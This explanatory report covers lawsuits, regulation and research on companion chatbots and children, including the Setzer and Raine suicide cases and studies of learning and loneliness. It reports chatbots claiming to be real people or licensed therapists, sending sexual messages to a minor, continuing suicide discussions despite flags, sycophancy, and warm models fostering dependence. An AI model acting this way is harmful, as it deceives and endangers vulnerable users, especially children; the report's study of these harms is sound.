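A companion chatbot is an AI program that people talk to over time as a friend, partner or confidant. Companies build some chatbots for this purpose, but many people also confide in general assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. Alarm about children using them grew after two American boys died by suicide, Sewell Setzer in 2024 and Adam Raine in 2025. Their parents sued the companies and testified before the Senate, and legislators proposed age limits, as town councils had done for arcades. The evidence differs from that in the earlier alarms over pinball, comic books and arcade games because the companies store the conversations, and lawyers can quote them in court. No court has decided whether a chatbot caused either death.

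### Sewell Setzer and Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI is an app where users chat with AI versions of celebrities and fictional figures, or with characters they make themselves. Former Google engineers Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded its developer, Character Technologies, in 2021. Until August 2024, the app was rated for children aged 12 and over.

Sewell, who lived in Florida, started using the app in April 2023, when he was 14, and mostly talked with characters from *Game of Thrones*. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, summarises the complaint in which his mother, Megan Garcia, described what followed. Within a few months he was spending more time alone and had left a school basketball team. He paid $9.99 a month for the premium version, and wrote in a journal that he could not go a day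 without the character he felt he had fallen in love with. A therapist diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder but did not know about the app, and blamed social media. Sewell died in February 2024, days after his parents had confiscated his phone. In the last exchange Garcia quoted, the character was still replying as a devoted lover.

Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google in October 2024. She alleged that they had released a dangerous product to children without proper warnings. The characters wrote hesitations such as "Uhm", displayed the dots that appear when a person is typing, and often insisted that they were real people. One character that Sewell used was presented as a licensed therapist. The app did not check users' ages or let users exclude indecent content. Garcia also objected to particular messages, including sexual ones and remarks about suicide.

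She also sued Google, alleging that engineers had first built the underlying model there and that Google had supplied the computing power. Google had also rehired the founders in August 2024 as part of a $2.7 billion licensing deal. A Google spokesman replied that the company "did not create, design, or manage" the app, according to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit* (2025).

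The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case. On 21 May 2025 she let most of the claims proceed, including negligence, failure to warn and deceptive trade practices, but rejected a claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress. The ruling did not determine why Sewell died, because at this stage an American judge assumes that the plaintiff's facts are true and asks whether the law would offer a remedy.

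No jury considered that question. In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas. The court filings did not disclose the terms, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026). JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that Conway's court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the dispute. Companies may settle to avoid legal costs and bad publicity, so the agreement is weak evidence that the app caused the death.

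### Whether a chatbot's output is speech

The companies mainly argued that the First Amendment protected everything the characters wrote. Conway accepted that Character Technologies could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but at that stage she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech. The company had compared its characters to those in video games, which the Supreme Court had given First Amendment protection in 2011. Conway wanted to know how the two were alike, and wrote that the defendants had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI that produces a chatbot's text.

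She questioned who, if anyone, was expressing something. People write the dialogue in a conventional video game, whereas nobody at Character Technologies wrote the messages that Sewell read. Conway drew on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a human being makes an expressive choice when a social media company lets an AI system decide which posts are hateful. Conway also quoted a 2002 decision that denied protection to games that are "merely digitized pinball machines", much the same comparison that Massachusetts judges had used against Marshfield's arcades.

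*Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), an article from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, called the ruling unfortunate. The free-speech group FIRE argued in a brief that Conway had broken with a long tradition of applying the First Amendment to new media. These critics have a good point that readers may want to receive a text no matter who or what composed it. But even if the chatbot's output were speech, Garcia might have won on some claims, because American law allows liability for certain kinds of speech, such as deceptive statements about a product.

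FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* explains that a defendant has no automatic right to appeal immediately when a federal judge refuses to dismiss a case. The parties settled *Garcia* before an appeals court ruled on whether the First Amendment protects chatbot output. Other judges do not have to follow Judge Conway's ruling, so the question remains open.

### Why parents sue over design

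American courts have usually protected entertainment companies from suits over the effects of their stories. Character Technologies pointed out that judges had dismissed such suits even when the alleged result was a child's suicide, according to AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*. In one case that Conway cited, a mother blamed the role-playing game *Dungeons & Dragons* for her son's suicide, and the court refused to apply product liability to the game's words and pictures. In another, a mother blamed a video game for the stabbing of her son, and the judge held that the ideas in the game were not a product.

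A suit over a defective design avoids some of these obstacles. Under strict product liability, a manufacturer can be responsible for harm from a defect even if it took reasonable care. Conway relied partly on a Florida case in which someone hit by a Lyft driver argued that the company's app had distracted the driver. The judge there treated the app as a product because the complaint was about how it worked. Conway reached a similar conclusion about Character.AI, but only for defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

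That distinction is clear for a missing age check, which has nothing to do with what a character says. It is much less clear for human mannerisms, which Garcia also called a design defect. A novelist might write "Uhm" to make a character sound nervous, and few people would call that a defect in the book. Conway did not have to sort the complaint feature by feature, because she thought the harmful conversations could not have happened without the alleged defects. A court that tries such a case will probably have to be more precise.

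Social media cases have made suits over harm to children look more promising. In March 2026, verdicts in state courts in New Mexico and California went against prominent social media companies for harm to minors, according to Bloomberg Law's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026). Social media companies can invoke Section 230, a 1996 law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. Chatbot companies may find it harder to use this law because their own software writes the replies.

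### Adam Raine and Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, first used ChatGPT for schoolwork and later confided in it about his mental health. He died in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria, sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had isolated Adam from his family and encouraged his suicide. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) described the case as the first of its kind against the company. The parents' lawyers counted 213 mentions of suicide in Adam's messages and 1,275 in ChatGPT's. They also alleged that OpenAI's monitoring software had flagged 377 messages for self-harm, yet the conversations continued.

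OpenAI answered in November that a full reading of the conversations showed that Adam's death "was not caused by ChatGPT". It said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that, by his own account, his suicidal thoughts had begun several years before he used it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025). OpenAI also argued that he had broken its terms of use, which required parental consent for users under 18.

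By then other people had sued. The plaintiffs' lawyers asked for a single judge to manage the California cases, arguing that all concerned the same product and the same alleged defects. These included a memory that stored intimate details, human-like expressions of empathy, and "sycophancy", a chatbot's tendency to agree with its user. The Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) contains the request and the February 2026 order granting it for 12 cases. OpenAI supported the arrangement and Matthew Raine opposed it. The order paused his case and the others until a trial judge took over.

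The coordinated cases were at an early stage in August, a year after the Raines sued. Judge Ethan Schulman was still appointing the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

Several of the plaintiffs are adults who say that ChatGPT drew them into delusions, so the litigation is wider than the typical media panic about the young. But children remain prominent in it. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents many of the plaintiffs, announced another suit, over the death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib. His family's lawyers say that conversations about philosophy with ChatGPT convinced him he could not live a good life. They also say that he had no history of mental health problems and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. If so, OpenAI could not answer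 this case as it answered the Raines', though the lack of another known cause would not prove that ChatGPT caused his death.

State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida did so in June 2026, and the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October. According to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the states mainly accuse the company of advertising as safe a product it had reason to know was harmful. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent. The eight October suits share lawyers and long identical passages, so they are close to a single accusation filed in eight courts, rather than eight independent findings.

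### What stored conversations can prove

Wertham could present one boy's remarks about comics as the testimony of several because nobody else could read his files. A chatbot company usually has a record of every message, and a court can order the company to produce it. The Raines found thousands of pages of conversations after Adam's death. Transcripts like these show what the software wrote and when, and whether it kept discussing a dangerous subject after suggesting a crisis line.

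Each side can still choose what to count. Some of ChatGPT's 1,275 mentions of suicide may have been in messages that also told Adam to seek help, so the Raines' number and OpenAI's may partly count the same replies. Neither number measures how the replies affected him. To judge that, a jury would have to read the conversations in order and hear from people who knew him.

Even a complete transcript cannot show what Adam would have done without ChatGPT. His earlier suicidal thoughts make it harder to attribute his death to the software alone, but OpenAI could still be responsible, because a badly designed product may do the most harm to people already at risk. The senators who held the 1954 comics hearings had a similar worry about children who were already disturbed.

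Families do not always get the whole record either. Garcia told a Senate hearing that Character Technologies had withheld some of her son's last messages as trade secrets. The stored conversations are evidence for her complaint, but in her written testimony Garcia (2025) also objected to a memory that "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids".

### The hearing, the inquiry and the companies' changes

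In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children. Meta said it had removed those passages. On 11 September the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer law, ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they made money from their chatbots and how they tested and monitored the chatbots' effects on children. The FTC issued the orders under its power to gather information for studies and did not accuse any of the companies of breaking the law.

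Garcia, Matthew Raine and a mother from Texas testified five days later before a Senate subcommittee led by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican. Representatives of the American Psychological Association and Common Sense Media, a group that advises parents, also spoke. The best-known witness at the 1954 comics hearings was a psychiatrist who described other people's children, whereas the parents in 2025 described their own and could quote the software's messages to them.

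OpenAI announced on the day of the hearing that it would estimate users' ages from how they used ChatGPT and give those it judged to be under 18 a more restricted version. At the end of the month it introduced parental controls that let parents set quiet hours, turn off memory and receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress. It started using the age estimates in January 2026.

Character Technologies went much further. On 29 October 2025 it announced that users under 18 would lose access to open-ended chat by 25 November. Until then it limited them to two hours a day, and it began using software and outside services to check ages. Younger users could still make videos and stories with its characters. Comic book publishers had kept their young readers by removing vampires and severed heads, and video game companies had added age labels, but Character Technologies withdrew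 its main product from minors before any American law required it to.

These changes show that the companies could have restricted children's use earlier, which helps plaintiffs who argue that a safer design was possible. When the Raines sued, OpenAI also acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. But a company may remove a feature because of a lawsuit or bad publicity, so the changes do not prove that the old design caused either death.

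### California's SB 243 and the GUARD Act

On 13 October 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 243, one of the first American laws on companion chatbots. It took effect in January 2026. An operator must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. For users it knows to be minors, it must also remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit images. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

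The law lets children keep using companion chatbots. On the same day, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that could foreseeably cause certain harms. He said the bill was so broad that it might stop minors from using such tools at all.

Two weeks later Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the GUARD Act, a federal bill that would forbid companies to provide AI companions to minors and require them to check every user's age by something more reliable than a typed date of birth. Chatbots would have to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a human. A company that knowingly or recklessly offered minors a chatbot that solicited sexual conduct, or one that encouraged suicide, could be fined up to $100,000.

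Congress had not passed the ban by June 2026, when PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026) described the states as filling a "policy vacuum". At the end of that month the House of Representatives overwhelmingly approved a children's online safety package. Its future was unclear because it differed from Senate bills, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). In August a Senate committee advanced four proposals of its own, some on chatbots. Several senators had called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

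Senators had meanwhile introduced milder alternatives to a ban. The SAFE KIDS Act, from John Curtis of Utah and Adam Schiff of California, would set federal rules on safety, privacy and parental control, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026) describes a July bill from Andy Kim and Jon Husted that would require parental safeguards and prohibit chatbots from encouraging self-harm or engaging in romantic interactions with children.

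### Other states and countries

Since November 2025, New York law has required operators of companion chatbots to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users of any age that they are not talking to a person. In June 2026 the legislature unanimously passed a much stricter bill, S 9051, which would bar companies from offering companion chatbots to anyone under 18. The attorney general could seek up to $25,000 per violation, according to Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026). The headline was premature because the bill still needed the governor's approval.

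Much depends on what counts as a companion. SB 243 covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. It leaves out customer-service bots and video game characters that talk only about the game and cannot discuss subjects such as self-harm. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies have been trying to write state rules that would exempt some of their main products. A narrow definition might cover an app such as Character.AI but leave out ChatGPT, the product in the Raines' case. One parent in McQue's report is Cynthia Montoya of Colorado, whose daughter Juliana started using chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year.

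Italy passed a general AI law in September 2025 that requires children under 14 to have a parent's consent to use AI systems. Australia's online safety regulator registered industry codes that, from March 2026, require companion chatbot services to check ages and keep minors away from sexual content and material that encourages self-harm. In December 2025 China's internet regulator published draft rules for human-like AI services. Minors would need a guardian's consent to use a chatbot for emotional companionship, and a human operator would have to take over when a user spoke of suicide.

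### How many people, and why a count does not show cause

Chatbot use has very quickly become common among teenagers. Common Sense Media surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 in the spring of 2025 and found that 72 per cent had tried an AI companion and about half used one at least a few times a month. The survey counted general assistants when teenagers used them as companions. In a Pew Research Center survey that autumn, 64 per cent of teenagers said they used chatbots. Only 9 per cent used Character.AI, while 59 per cent used ChatGPT.

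In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had around 800 million weekly users at the time, so this came to about 1.2 million people. The estimate covered all ages and did not count children separately.

It also does not show that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal. In a 2023 federal survey, 20 per cent of American high school students said they had seriously considered suicide in the past year, and 16 per cent had made a plan. Some people with such thoughts will write about them to any service that hundreds of millions use. The same problem arose with the comic book readers in Wertham's clinic. To establish cause, a researcher would need to know whether ChatGPT users became suicidal more often than similar people who did not use it. Experiments on chatbot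 use can make such comparisons for common feelings, but suicide is too rare for them to study directly.

The count also combines people harmed by a conversation with people helped by one. Someone who tells ChatGPT about a plan and then calls a relative at its suggestion counts the same as someone who becomes more determined to carry it out.

Rare events are difficult to count accurately, too. If the detection software correctly cleared 99.9 per cent of users who showed no sign of planning, it would still wrongly flag about 800,000 of 800 million people. OpenAI cautioned that small changes in measurement could alter the numbers considerably.

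The estimate is more useful for showing how many people harmful replies could affect. If 1 per cent of those 1.2 million people received a harmful answer, that would be 12,000 people a week. OpenAI reported at the same time that its newest model had met the company's standards in 91 per cent of test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77 per cent for the previous version. The company chose difficult conversations for the test, so the failure rate in ordinary use was probably lower. The improvement shows that developers can change how a chatbot handles such conversations, which is what the plaintiffs mean by "design".

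### Is it a moral panic?

In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) urges legislators to avoid "moral panic" about chatbots. ITIF, which promoted Grady and Castro's model of the panic cycle, published the report. Ambrose argues that legislators reflexively try to protect children from every new technology, and that many of the nearly 100 state bills on chatbots copy ineffective measures from social media regulation, such as age verification and blanket bans. Ambrose prefers better parental controls, industry standards and safeguards against documented harms.

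Alarm about companion chatbots resembles the earlier panics in other ways. Very few deaths are known relative to the number of teenagers who use chatbots, but a single story about a grieving family can influence people more than any statistic, as the severed head on Gaines's comic book cover did in 1954. Politicians of both parties have taken up the cause. Sewell's therapist, who did not know about the chatbot, blamed social media, which already worried many adults. Adults may now be making the same mistake by blaming chatbots when a child has several troubles at once.

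Age checks attract the most specific criticism. A company cannot identify the children among its users without checking the adults too, usually by examining an identity document, scanning a face or guessing from behaviour. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, opposed the GUARD Act partly because it would make people give up their privacy to use a chatbot. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers might have obtained about 70,000 users' identity photographs, which a contractor had handled in disputes over age. Software that guesses ages avoids some of this risk, but it will treat some adults as children and miss some children. A ban may also send teenagers to less careful services abroad, much as Canada's law on crime comics failed to reach publishers in the United States.

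Parents and their lawyers reply that they base their claims on particular messages that a company's software sent to a particular child, not on a general dislike of a new medium. Critics of pinball and *Death Race* had no evidence this direct. Unlike a comic book, which showed every reader the same pictures, a chatbot responds to a boy who says he wants to die, often at night with no one else present, and its reply can make matters better or worse.

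The reply is convincing about how some chatbots behaved, and courts can act on it without knowing the average effect on all teenagers. A car with faulty brakes is defective even if most of its drivers arrive safely. The reply is less convincing as an argument for banning companion chatbots for everyone under 18. Lawyers collect conversations that ended badly, and nobody has collected the others in the same way. A legislature therefore cannot learn from the lawsuits what teenagers who find the conversations harmless or helpful would lose under a ban.

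## Studies of what AI does to thinking, learning and mood

Researchers have measured brain activity, test scores and loneliness to find out how AI affects ordinary users, not just the people in the lawsuits. Some of this work was hurried and has misled the public about both benefits and harms. A paper published in May 2025 reported large learning gains from ChatGPT, but the journal retracted it 11 months later. In June 2025 a small MIT study of essay writing led to headlines that ChatGPT was making people stupid, a claim the lead researcher rejected. Larger experiments have since found modest effects on learning, some good and some bad, and very little effect on loneliness or mental health over four weeks. The two main trials of loneliness recruited only adults, so they cannot settle the argument about children.

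### The MIT essay study and its headlines

Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab released *Your Brain on ChatGPT* as a preprint, before peer review. They had 54 people write essays while scalp electrodes recorded their brains' electrical activity (electroencephalography, or EEG). One group of 18 used ChatGPT, another used a search engine, and a third wrote without any tool. After three sessions, 18 people returned for a fourth, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote unaided and those who had written unaided used ChatGPT.

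The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity, a measure of how closely the signals at different electrodes are related. This group also felt the least ownership of their essays and remembered them worst. *PAUSE* (2026), a paper on a tool that helps people reflect on their use of AI, notes that some effects lingered when the group later wrote unaided. Kosmyna's team called the reduced engagement "cognitive debt".

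Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, praised the data collection but thought the conclusions went too far. They calculated that a study of this design needed about 159 participants to reliably detect a medium-sized effect. Small studies can miss real effects, and they tend to exaggerate the ones they find because only unusually large differences reach statistical significance. Some comparisons between essay topics were based on two to four essays per group.

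The EEG analysis involved up to 1,000 statistical tests. At the usual threshold, 1,000 tests would produce about 50 "significant" results even if ChatGPT had no effect. Kosmyna's team corrected for this, but Stanković and colleagues could not tell how strictly or how consistently. They also found that the preprint contradicted itself about whether people who had switched from ChatGPT to writing unaided quoted their essays more or less accurately than those who had switched the other way.

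Even a sound EEG result would have been only an indirect measure of what parents and teachers care about. Weaker connectivity may reflect lower motivation or a different strategy, and being able to quote a sentence doesn't show that someone understands the argument. The quoting result is also unsurprising, because people who let software write part of an essay have less of their own wording to remember. People who used a search engine quoted their essays about as well as those who used nothing, which doesn't fit the idea that any outside help creates "cognitive debt".

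The press went much further than the preprint. Chow, in *Time*, reported that ChatGPT users "got lazier with each subsequent essay". The Decoder ran the headline *ChatGPT might be draining your brain, MIT warns*, and Transformer's *No, ChatGPT isn’t ‘making us stupid’* describes how the coverage grew into claims that ChatGPT was making people dumber. Kosmyna and Hauptmann (2025), in *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"*, asked journalists to avoid phrases such as "brain rot", "brain damage" and "terrifying findings". They also complained that many people had used AI to summarise the paper.

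The researchers were partly responsible for the headlines. Their title recalls an American anti-drug advertisement, "This is your brain on drugs", and "cognitive debt" sounds like a lasting injury. They released the work before review because they thought the topic was urgent. Their employer, the MIT Media Lab, then celebrated the publicity in *Media Lab Brain Study on ChatGPT Sparks Global Media Coverage*. But Kosmyna acknowledged the study's limited scope, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), and Wertham never did the same for his clinical cases.

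### The retracted paper on learning gains

Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan of Hangzhou Normal University combined 51 studies of ChatGPT in education and reported a "large positive" effect on learning performance (*g* = 0.867). This means that students using ChatGPT scored on average 0.867 standard deviations higher than students taught without it, which would put the average ChatGPT student ahead of about 81 per cent of the other group. They suggested that governments could promote ChatGPT in schools and universities.

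Their paper received 492,000 visits on the publisher's site, according to Government Technology's *Science Journal Retracts Oft-Cited Paper on Positive Impact of ChatGPT* (2026). The World Happiness Report (2026) notes that policymakers and the public often learn what the science shows from summaries of this kind. An error in one can therefore do more damage than an error in a single experiment.

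Critics responded within weeks. After two weeks of correspondence with Wang and Fan failed to resolve the problems, Magnus Ingebrigtsen and Marko Lukic, of the Arctic University of Norway, called for a retraction in *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025) About ChatGPT*. They argued that Wang and Fan's own chart implied an effect closer to 0.5, according to Plagiarism Today's *Study Claiming AI Helps Students Learn Retracted* (2026). Another critique, *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals No Evidence for the Effect of ChatGPT*, found no evidence of a benefit after adjusting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. The journal retracted the paper on 22 April 2026, citing discrepancies that undermined the editor's confidence in it.

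Many of the underlying studies could not have shown what ChatGPT does to learning, however well a meta-analysis combined them. Lawson, Martella and colleagues (2026) re-examined each one in *Color Me Confounded*. The 51 papers included a duplicate, a retracted paper, another meta-analysis and a study with no comparison group. After removing these and two studies in which students never used ChatGPT themselves, they had 46 comparisons left to check.

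Students with and without ChatGPT clearly received the same kind of teaching, the same practice for the test and the same amount of time in only three of the 46 comparisons. At least one of these clearly differed in 17, and the rest gave too little information to tell. If one class gets ChatGPT's feedback on its essays and the other gets no feedback, the first may improve more simply because it got feedback, which a teacher could also have given.

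In eight comparisons, students in the ChatGPT group could use it during the final test. That is like comparing an open-book exam with a closed-book one. In a translation experiment, for example, one group translated the test passage with ChatGPT while the other worked by hand, so the result reflects ChatGPT's ability to translate rather than what the students learned.

An earlier meta-analysis by Deng and colleagues reported an effect of 0.70 but had the same weakness. Only six of its 63 comparisons clearly met the three conditions. It also does little to confirm Wang and Fan's result, because the two meta-analyses shared 31 papers.

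Newer meta-analyses still tend to find a benefit, but their estimates of its size differ. *A Meta-Analysis of ChatGPT's Influence on Learning Achievement* (Doo and Park, 2026) reports a moderate benefit from 22 publications. For mathematics, *LLAMA LIMA* (2026), a continually updated meta-analysis, estimates an effect size of 0.50 after adjusting for publication bias, with a plausible range from 0.00 to 0.72. For programming, *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) finds a much smaller gain, which varies between 0.06 and 0.21 depending on which single study the researchers leave out. Combining studies cannot correct a fault that most of them share, so well-designed new experiments are more useful than another meta-analysis.

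### Experiments that test people without AI

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, American adults recruited online solved 12 fraction problems, and some of the adults had an AI assistant that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People who had used AI solved 57 per cent of these, compared with 74 per cent for the others.

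This comparison was unfair, as Liu and colleagues explain. They had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people who were bad at fractions could pass that test by asking the AI. The rule removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only six of the 191 with it, so the AI group kept more of its weak solvers.

The second experiment tested everyone on easy fractions before giving out the assistant. The gap on the final problems was smaller this time, at 71 per cent against 77 per cent, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. People who had used AI also skipped slightly more problems, but that difference was small enough to be due to chance, which weakens the title's claim about persistence.

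Results varied with how people used the assistant. Those who mostly asked it for answers solved 65 per cent of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76 per cent, about the same as the comparison group, which had worked without AI. But participants chose how to use the assistant, and the few who ignored it altogether solved 89 per cent, far more than the comparison group, even though neither group had used AI. At least part of the difference between kinds of user therefore probably comes from ability or motivation.

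Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite overall result. They registered their trial publicly and supervised it in person. Undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay about it, with or without AI, and then took a test unaided. Those given access to AI scored higher, and a smaller advantage remained a week later. The advantage lasted among students who used AI as a tutor and faded among those who had it write for them.

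Differences between the tasks help reconcile the two experiments' results. The fraction solvers lost practice at the skill being tested, and they had no stake in learning it because their pay did not depend on correct answers. The students spent less time writing and more time reading about the subject they would be tested on. In both experiments, people who handed the whole task to the software did worse in the end. Neither experiment lasted long enough to show how years of use affect a child's education.

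*PAUSE* describes a 2026 analysis of records from ordinary study, covering 3.2 million interactions with a tutoring program over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problems AI could do for them, and they later remembered less in supervised tests. Poorer recall is closer to the harm teachers fear than an EEG reading is, but other things also changed in schools during those ten years.

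### Two four-week trials of loneliness

Fang, Liu and other researchers from MIT and OpenAI ran a trial of chatbot use and loneliness, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025). They asked American adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 completed the study. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they chose. They preregistered their questions and hypotheses.

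On average, participants were very slightly less lonely at the end and spent slightly less time with other people. The trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues could not rule out the holidays or the time of year as the cause. In an earlier experiment, reported in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people felt less lonely after a week of talking to a chatbot, but loneliness also fell in the control group.

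More alarmingly, heavier users ended up lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable. But the researchers had not assigned people to heavy or light use. Lonely people may talk to a chatbot for longer, just as aggressive children may choose violent games. The researchers adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, which helps, but somebody whose marriage broke down in the second week might have become lonelier and also talked to the chatbot more.

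The difference was also tiny. A substantial increase in daily use (one standard deviation) was associated with a rise of 0.03 points on a loneliness scale from 1 to 4. Participants averaged little more than five minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged under half an hour, so the trial provides very little evidence about people who talk to a companion for hours.

Comparisons between the randomly assigned groups are better evidence about cause. At equal levels of use, people who talked to ChatGPT by voice were slightly less lonely than those who typed. But the voice versions also led people to talk for longer, so comparing people at equal levels of use partly undoes the benefit of random assignment.

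*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a stronger test. Most of the researchers worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, or at Oxford. In their preregistered trial, 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89 per cent finished. The researchers adjusted the model's internal workings so that it acted warm and eager for a relationship, cold and formal, or somewhere in between.

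People at first rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but the gap had shrunk to four points by the twentieth conversation. Sadness at the end of conversations grew over the month, and faster with the warm versions. Kirk and colleagues compare this to dependence, in which people want something more while liking it less. They estimated that for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, one more would show that pattern.

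Warmth made no detectable difference to depression, anxiety, loneliness or general wellbeing. The estimated effect on emotional health was zero, with a margin of error of about a twentieth of a standard deviation either way, so the trial could have detected even a small average effect. However, participants who discussed their feelings ended the month in marginally worse emotional health than those who discussed politics.

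These results equally weaken the claims that a friendly chatbot soon harms a typical adult and that it cures loneliness. They are weaker evidence on how using a chatbot compares with not using one, because the only such comparison was with 1,506 other people who had a single conversation, and the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two groups. The signs of dependence also need caution, because sadness rose mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot, and a questionnaire answer about a goodbye falls well short of a diagnosis of addiction.

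*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews two experiments that compare chatbots with human company. In one, an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as a conversation with a stranger. In the other, texting another person every day worked better than a chatbot, but the human pairs had briefly met in person beforehand, which may have given them an advantage.

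People who already use companion chatbots are harder to study. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, of whom only 439 answered a second survey about a year later. It linked continued companionship with lower wellbeing, but these people had chosen to use the app. The result would also change if the happiest users had lost interest or the unhappiest had stopped answering surveys. The researchers used a statistical correction for the dropouts, which works only if its assumptions about the missing people are right.

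### Who holds the data

Technology companies control much of the evidence about their own products, and they pay for part of the research. The MIT and OpenAI trial had eleven authors, four of whom worked for OpenAI. The company provided the accounts and removed personal information from the conversations before passing them to MIT. This protected the participants, but it made the outside researchers dependent on the company whose product they were testing. Atari's support for research on arcades created a similar conflict of interest, although Atari had no record of what each player did.

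The records also make better research possible. Fang and colleagues could analyse more than 300,000 messages instead of relying on what people remembered. Kirk and colleagues used an openly available model, Llama 3.1, so that they could alter it themselves without depending on a company, but it was far smaller than the leading commercial systems.

Preregistration makes selective reporting harder whoever pays for a study, but it cannot force a company to release data it prefers to keep. Outsiders can at least find errors in published figures much faster than in the 1950s. Nobody could compare Wertham's book with his files for more than half a century. Wang and Fan's critics could check their figures against the published studies within weeks, though the journal took until the following April to act. Less famous errors can last longer. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of chatbot-assisted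 language learning*, corrected a results table in their 2023 meta-analysis.

### Why the research lags, and what to do meanwhile

*Fixing the science of digital technology harms* (Orben and Matias, 2025) begins with Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London who died by suicide in 2017. A coroner's inquest found that online content had contributed to her death, while scientists were still debating whether such technology harms people. In 2020, Orben described how researchers start again with each new medium. She and Matias now put more of the blame on companies.

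In their account, companies release products first and leave safety research to universities, which have less money and little access to data. Good evidence of cause and effect therefore comes late or not at all, which makes it hard for governments to regulate and gives companies even less reason to pay for research. They add that some executives demand proof but decline to fund the research that could provide it.

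The products also change faster than researchers can study them. Fang and colleagues tested GPT-4o, but by 2026 Liu and colleagues were using GPT-5. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer ones behaved more as if they wanted a relationship, with scores rising by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale. A reassuring result from 2023 may not apply to the chatbot a teenager uses today, and the company may have fixed the fault that produced an alarming one.

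Orben and Matias propose "minimum viable evidence", a lower standard of proof for starting to test remedies. Matias said in a University of Cambridge account of the paper that "everyone loses" when science about the impacts of new technologies is too slow. Panels of experts or members of the public would set the standard, and it would fall further if a company obstructed research or hid its own safety tests. Researchers would try out safer designs while still studying the harm. Orben and Matias also want public registries of harms, like those for polluted rivers and car crashes.

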